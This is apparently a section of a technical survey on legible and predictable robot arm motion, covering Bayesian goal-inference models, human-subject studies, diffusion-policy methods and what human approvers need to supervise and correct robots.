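For legibility, the robot needs a model of how an onlooker guesses the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa use Bayes' rule. If the gripper started at $S$ and has reached $Q$, the probability that it is heading for goal $G$ is

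$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\exp(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q))}{\exp(-V_G(S))}\,P(G).$$

Here $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest cost of getting from $Q$ to $G$, $P(G)$ is how likely the onlooker thought that goal was beforehand, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula compares the cost of reaching a goal by way of the path so far with the cost of going there directly. A goal becomes less probable as the path becomes more of a detour on the way to it. Strictly, the onlooker should consider every way the robot could finish the motion, but the formula uses only the lowest-cost one.

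Let $p(t)$ be the probability that this formula gives the true goal at time $t$, and let $T$ be the duration of the motion. The legibility score is a weighted average of $p(t)$:

$$\text{legibility} = \int_0^T f(t)\,p(t)\,dt, \qquad \text{for example with } f(t) = \frac{2(T-t)}{T^2}.$$

This weight falls steadily to zero, so a path scores well only if it reveals the goal early.

### A reach for the cup

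Suppose the gripper starts at $(0, 0)$, with the glass at $(-0.3, 1)$ and the cup at $(0.3, 1)$, all in metres. Let the cost be 10 times the path length, and suppose the onlooker initially considers both objects equally likely. The straight path to the cup is 1.044 m long. Halfway along it, at $(0.15, 0.5)$, the cup is 0.522 m away and the glass is 0.673 m away. The cost already spent is the same for both goals and cancels, so the probability of the cup is

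$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(0.673-0.522)}} \approx 0.82.$$

Now suppose the gripper swings out to $(0.35, 0.5)$ before turning towards the cup. At the bend, it is 0.502 m from the cup and 0.820 m from the glass, which raises the probability to 0.96.

| Distance forward | Probability of the cup, straight path | Probability of the cup, bent path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 m | 0.82 | 0.96 |
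| 0.75 m | 0.96 | 0.99 |

If the gripper moves forward at a steady rate, the legibility score is about 0.70 for the straight path and 0.80 for the bent one. But the bent path is 6.6% longer, which adds 0.69 to the cost and makes it about half as predictable, since $e^{-0.69}$ is about 0.50.

If the robot moves at a speed that covers the straight path in four seconds, the onlooker would be 90% sure that it is heading for the cup after about 2.5 seconds on the straight path and 1.8 seconds on the bent one. The bent path would take about a quarter of a second longer to finish.

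The factor of 10 represents how strongly the onlooker expects the robot to take short paths, and the results depend heavily on it. With a factor of 1, the two halfway probabilities would be 0.54 and 0.58, and bending the path would hardly help. Only experiments with people can show which value is realistic.

### What observers expected and guessed

Dragan and Srinivasa showed videos to 432 people online to test whether predictability and legibility conflict in practice. Each video showed a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human reaching for one of two objects close together. Some reaches were direct, and others swung out to the side.

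One group of participants knew the target. They drew the path they expected, watched a video and rated on a seven-point scale how well the motion matched their expectation. The direct reaches scored 0.8 points higher on average. The difference appeared for the dot and the human but not for HERB, even though HERB's direct reach had the higher predictability score under the formula (0.54 against 0.42).

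The researchers then asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that moving straight would knock over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object as a prop. People seem to share an idea of how a dot or a human arm moves, but not of how an unfamiliar robot does.

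The remaining participants did not know the target and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it. A wrong guess scored zero, and a correct one scored more the earlier it came. Scores averaged 6.75 for the exaggerated reaches and 5.73 for the direct ones, while random guesses at random times would average 2.5. The type of reach had a statistically significant but small effect, explaining about 2% of the variation in scores.

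### When exaggeration goes too far

*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) describes a computer search that starts with the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise its legibility score. The path bends away from the wrong object because that makes the object a less probable goal, although nobody programmed the search to exaggerate.

The search can also keep bending the path indefinitely. In the kitchen example, the gripper could swing three metres to the right before turning back to the cup. At the bend, the calculated probability that the cup is the goal would be 0.997, higher than for the modest detour, although the path would be more than five times as long as the straight one. A real onlooker would probably think the robot was broken. The formula doesn't allow for this because it assumes that the robot is heading for one of the listed goals.

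Dragan and Srinivasa therefore added a limit on total cost, $C[\xi] \le \beta$, which they call a trust region. The search may raise legibility only within this limit. In the kitchen example, the bent path costs 11.1 and the straight one 10.4, so a limit of 11.2 would allow the bend but not much more.

To find the right limit, the researchers made seven videos of a moving dot, one with the most predictable path and six with limits that doubled from 10 to 320. They measured cost by squared velocity instead of length, so these values don't carry over to the kitchen example. Of 320 people recruited online, 297 gave usable answers, and each saw one video. Every limit from 20 upwards gave significantly better scores than the predictable path. The average score peaked at 40 and then levelled off.

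The researchers had expected scores to fall at the highest limits. They did not, apparently because people could choose when to answer. With the most exaggerated path, people tended to guess at the very start or wait until the end, so their answers revealed little about the middle of the path.

In a follow-up, 90 people saw the first half of a motion and then guessed its goal. They were more often right, and more confident, with a limit of 40 than with the predictable path or a limit of 320. With a limit of 320, they were also significantly more likely to think the dot was heading for neither object.

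Exaggeration can also create a physical risk. When the researchers added an obstacle to the scene, the search moved the path much closer to it than an observer would expect, because this helped distinguish the two goals. In the kitchen, a motion that makes clear the robot is reaching for the cup could pass close to a jug on the other side.

### Working alongside a robot

In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan tested how a robot's motion affects its teamwork with people who had to infer its goals to do their part of a shared physical task. Predictable motion led to more effective and fluent teamwork than motion planned only to reach the goal without a collision, and legible motion improved teamwork further, though by a smaller margin.

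*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) reports a test in which people steered a physical robot together with software that guessed their goal. When the robot moved legibly, people could see which goal it had inferred and leave more of the work to it. Their effort fell by 27%, but the average task took 11.13 seconds instead of 9.91. This resembles the earlier finding that people left the controls alone for longer when a headset drew ghost grippers along the route, except that here the robot's own movement showed people its inferred goal without a headset.

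### Formulas compared with people's guesses

Many researchers have since proposed their own legibility scores. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) compares ten of them from six papers. Researchers usually test a score on the path it rates best, but Wallkotter and colleagues designed a set of paths by hand and checked whether each score agreed with people's guesses.

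In the first test, 640 people watched videos of a Franka arm reaching for one of three objects. Each person saw one of eight paths, stopped at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the motion, and guessed the target each time. Most scores had a correlation of around 0.5 with the share of correct guesses. The method that matched most closely uses people's guesses in its calculation, so it takes as much work as running the experiment.

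Some scores correlated negatively with correct guesses because they penalised long paths, and people guessed better after seeing more of the path. The same effect may have inflated the other scores' correlations. Any number that rises as the gripper approaches its target will correlate with correct guesses in such data, even if it doesn't distinguish clear paths from ambiguous ones.

In the second test, 102 people saw the first half of two simulated reaches from one of three angles. The straighter reach scored higher on Dragan and colleagues' legibility measure, but people guessed better from the other one. This is only one error, since the test included only two reaches. The viewing angle also changed how often people guessed correctly, and eight of the ten scores don't account for it. A bend that is obvious from the front of the counter may be hard to see from the side. The approver's position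 therefore matters for judging the arm's motion as well as for reading a preview.

Overall, Wallkotter and colleagues recommend a score by Bodden and colleagues that uses the gripper's velocity. *Through the Clutter* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024) then tested a planner based on Bodden's method in scenes more like a real workbench. Forty people watched Baxter robots reach for one of five evenly spaced objects or one of 20 crowded together. The robots paused along the way, and people ranked the objects they thought the robots might be reaching for.

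The researchers compared Bodden's planner with their own, which moves the gripper as if the target attracted it and every other object repelled it. With five objects, the two planners did about equally well. With 20, people's guesses were significantly closer to the target under the new planner, but for both planners the guesses were much worse than with five objects. Some decline was inevitable, since a random guess is right 20% of the time with five objects and 5% with 20.

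Participants also complained about sharp turns, and many asked for straight lines. On a crowded counter, a detour away from one object often leads towards another, so exaggerating the motion helps less. Dragan and Srinivasa had found an extreme case with three objects in a row, where the most legible path to the middle object was also the most predictable.

### Legible motion from generative policies

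These planners search for a path with a known cost, whereas a generative policy learns its motions from demonstrations. Demonstrators reach for a cup in many ways, some of which reveal their goal more clearly than others. Legibility Diffuser (Bronars, Cheng and Xu, 2024) steers a diffusion policy towards the clearest of these motions.

At each round of noise removal, Legibility Diffuser makes three estimates of the noise: one for the true goal $g^*$, one for the other goal $g^-$ and one for no particular goal. It combines them as

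$$\bar\varepsilon = (1+w)\,\varepsilon(g^*) - \alpha w\,\varepsilon(g^-) - (1-\alpha)\,w\,\varepsilon(\varnothing),$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the steering and $\alpha$ is the share directed away from the other goal. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $w$ is 0.5, and that the estimate for the cup would move part of the path 2 cm to the right while the one for the glass would move it 2 cm to the left. The combined estimate moves it $1.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 2 = 4$ cm to the right. The policy thus exaggerates whatever distinguishes the two goals in its training data.

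The method reduces $w$ as the motion proceeds, which Bronars and colleagues found critical for keeping the success rate high. Near the end, the gripper has to close on the cup, and a push away from the glass could make it miss. The method also needs, as an input, the other goal an onlooker might have in mind. A VLA that receives only "move the cup to the sink" doesn't have that input, so someone would have to specify the glass.

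*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) makes legibility adjustable on a scale from −1 for the most ambiguous motion to 1 for the most legible, with 0 meant to give predictable motion. One diffusion model generates a short path for the chosen setting, and a second turns that path into robot actions.

To label the training paths, the researchers calculate the probability $P(g^* \mid x)$ of the true goal from how close the gripper's position $x$ is to each goal. Each position then receives a penalty of

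$$\phi(x) = -\log P(g^* \mid x).$$

The penalty is 0.69 when two goals are equally likely and 0.04 when the true goal has a probability of 0.96. Penalties early in a path count more toward its total. The researchers rank all paths to a goal by total penalty and spread the ranks evenly from −1 to 1. A setting of 0 therefore gives the path in the middle of the ranking, which may not be the one a person would expect.

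In simulated reaching tasks, the robot always reached its target, and the penalty fell smoothly as the researchers increased the setting. The intermediate path could help an approver because software could draw it before the second model generates any actions. The software would still have to check that those actions follow the path.

Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) automated the choice between legible and efficient motion in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*. They left a trained diffusion policy unchanged and added two small networks that adjust its output. One network learned from the most legible 20% of the demonstrations and the other from the most efficient 20%. Software draws an ellipse that covers the area between the robot and its goal and extends past the goal. If another possible goal lies inside the ellipse, the software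 treats the scene as ambiguous and uses the legible style. Otherwise it uses the efficient style.

The researchers compared the three policies on a simulated arm reaching for one of two blocks. In the table, separation measures how far the gripper stays from the wrong block, with more weight on the early part of the motion. Higher numbers are better in every column.

| Policy | Separation, ambiguous scene | Efficiency, ambiguous scene | Separation, clear scene | Efficiency, clear scene |
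|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Style-conditioned policy | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Legibility Diffuser exaggerates its motion even when the target is obvious, whereas the style-conditioned policy takes a more direct path in clear scenes. All three methods reached the target more than 98% of the time. The researchers rebuilt Legibility Diffuser because no official code was available, so different tuning might have made its motion less extreme.

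No one tested these three methods by asking people to guess the robot's goal. Bronars et al. and Jacquet Crétides et al. also ran their policies on real arms, but still measured legibility with a formula. The separation score doesn't include the position of the true goal, so a gripper that moved away from both the cup and the glass would score well at first. The lack of human testing is a serious gap because people in the dot experiments became less sure of the goal when the motion was too exaggerated, and some of the highest-scoring motions may already be too exaggerated.

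### What an approver needs

Legibility matters most to people who don't know the goal, such as someone who walks into the kitchen while the arm is moving. The approver chose the goal, so they learn little from a detour that reveals it. The detour also makes the motion longer and may take the arm closer to other objects. Predictable motion is usually better for the approver, because anything unexpected is then more likely to be a sign of trouble.

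The answers about HERB suggest that predictability is hard to achieve without a preview, since people had no common expectation for the robot to match. A preview can supply one, because an approver who has seen the arm pass to the left of the glass will expect that path, even if they would have guessed another. A planner aiming for predictability would then minimize distance from the approved path rather than path length.

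Legibility may still help an approver if the robot could have misunderstood the instruction. If a VLA is reaching for the glass instead of the cup, an early bend towards the glass gives the approver more time to stop the robot. The same mathematics could apply to routes. Dragan and Srinivasa note that an observer can infer any outcome in this way, so a policy could exaggerate the start of a motion to show whether the robot will pass to the left or right of an obstacle. An approver who had accepted the left route would then notice a switch to the right sooner.

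Predictability and legibility don't ensure that the robot repeats the motion it showed. If the glass stands directly between the gripper and its destination, the routes to the left and right of it are mirror images. They are equally predictable when predictability is scored by path length, and equally legible if both reveal the destination equally early. A stochastic policy could show one and execute the other.

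Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that a robot can make its goal clear and still surprise people by replanning abruptly, jittering or recovering from a mistake in an odd way. They recommend that replanning and recovery should also look recognisable.

Training a policy for one style could reduce substitution error as a side effect, because the policy then draws from a narrower range of motions. In Jacquet Crétides and colleagues' examples from a navigation task, the original diffusion policy spreads over many routes, while the two legibility methods keep to fewer. However, the style-conditioned policy switches style at a sharp boundary. If the approver accepts a direct path and someone then moves the glass a centimetre across the edge of the ellipse, the robot could take a curved path instead.

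### How competence and legibility affect corrections

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew the goal. Sixty people each watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. They saw no preview, but they could push the arm towards the right hole if they thought the robot was about to fail.

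Half the participants had a competent robot, which would have succeeded in 75% of trials without help, and half had an incompetent one, which would have succeeded in 25%. The arm moved in one of three ways: directly, with a legible exaggeration, or misleadingly, by first heading for a hole other than its target. Each of the six conditions had ten participants.

Legibility had no significant effect on how many failures people missed or how many unnecessary corrections they made, and there was no evidence that people corrected legible motion earlier. Ten people per condition could easily be too few to detect a moderate effect. The design may also have limited how much legibility could help, because in half of the intended failures the robot was heading for bare workbench near the right hole, and exaggeration that helps people tell the holes apart doesn't reveal a near miss.

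The reported effects of competence are larger but puzzling. Wang and colleagues report that people missed 11.3% of the necessary corrections with the incompetent robot and 2.8% with the competent one. People also corrected 2.0% of the incompetent robot's attempts that would have succeeded, and 9.8% of the competent robot's. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

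These figures conflict with another result in the same paper. The incompetent robot was going to fail in 48 of its 64 trials, so missing 11.3% of those would leave each person with about 5.4 uncorrected failures. People also left alone nearly all of the 16 trials in which the robot was going to succeed, so failures should make up about a quarter of the uncorrected trials, but the paper reports 4.1%.

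The numbers fit much better if the labels "competent" and "incompetent" were swapped in the analysis. Missing 11.3% of the competent robot's 16 failures leaves 1.8 among about 49 uncorrected trials, or 3.7%. The same calculation for the other group gives 8.6%, compared with a published 7.1%, and averaging over individuals could explain the difference. If the labels were swapped, people missed more failures when the robot was usually right, as the researchers had predicted. That would be a warning for approval systems, because approvers would become less reliable as policies improve. The original data are needed to determine the direction of the effect.

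With both direct and legible motion, people made their first correction when, on average, only 4% to 16% of the planned path remained. This was early enough to move a shape to another hole, but would often be too late to prevent a collision halfway along the route. People may have waited because many failures became visible only near the end.

Corrections could also help researchers measure what people expect, instead of assuming that they expect the shortest path. Pagliarani and colleagues propose fitting a model $p_H$ of people's expectations to demonstrations of how they would do the task. The predictability of a trajectory with $N$ steps is then

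$$\frac{1}{N}\log p_H(\xi \mid g^*, s),$$

where $s$ describes the situation. They would refine the model with data from supervised runs, giving more weight to motions that people are likely to let through without intervening.

No experiment has yet tested this proposal, and it treats silence as partial agreement. In Wang and colleagues' study, people let some failures through in every condition, and the model would count those as motions they expected. People may also let a surprising motion continue because it looks harmless. Asking approvers to draw the path they expect before seeing the preview, as Dragan and Srinivasa did with their videos, would measure expectations more directly.
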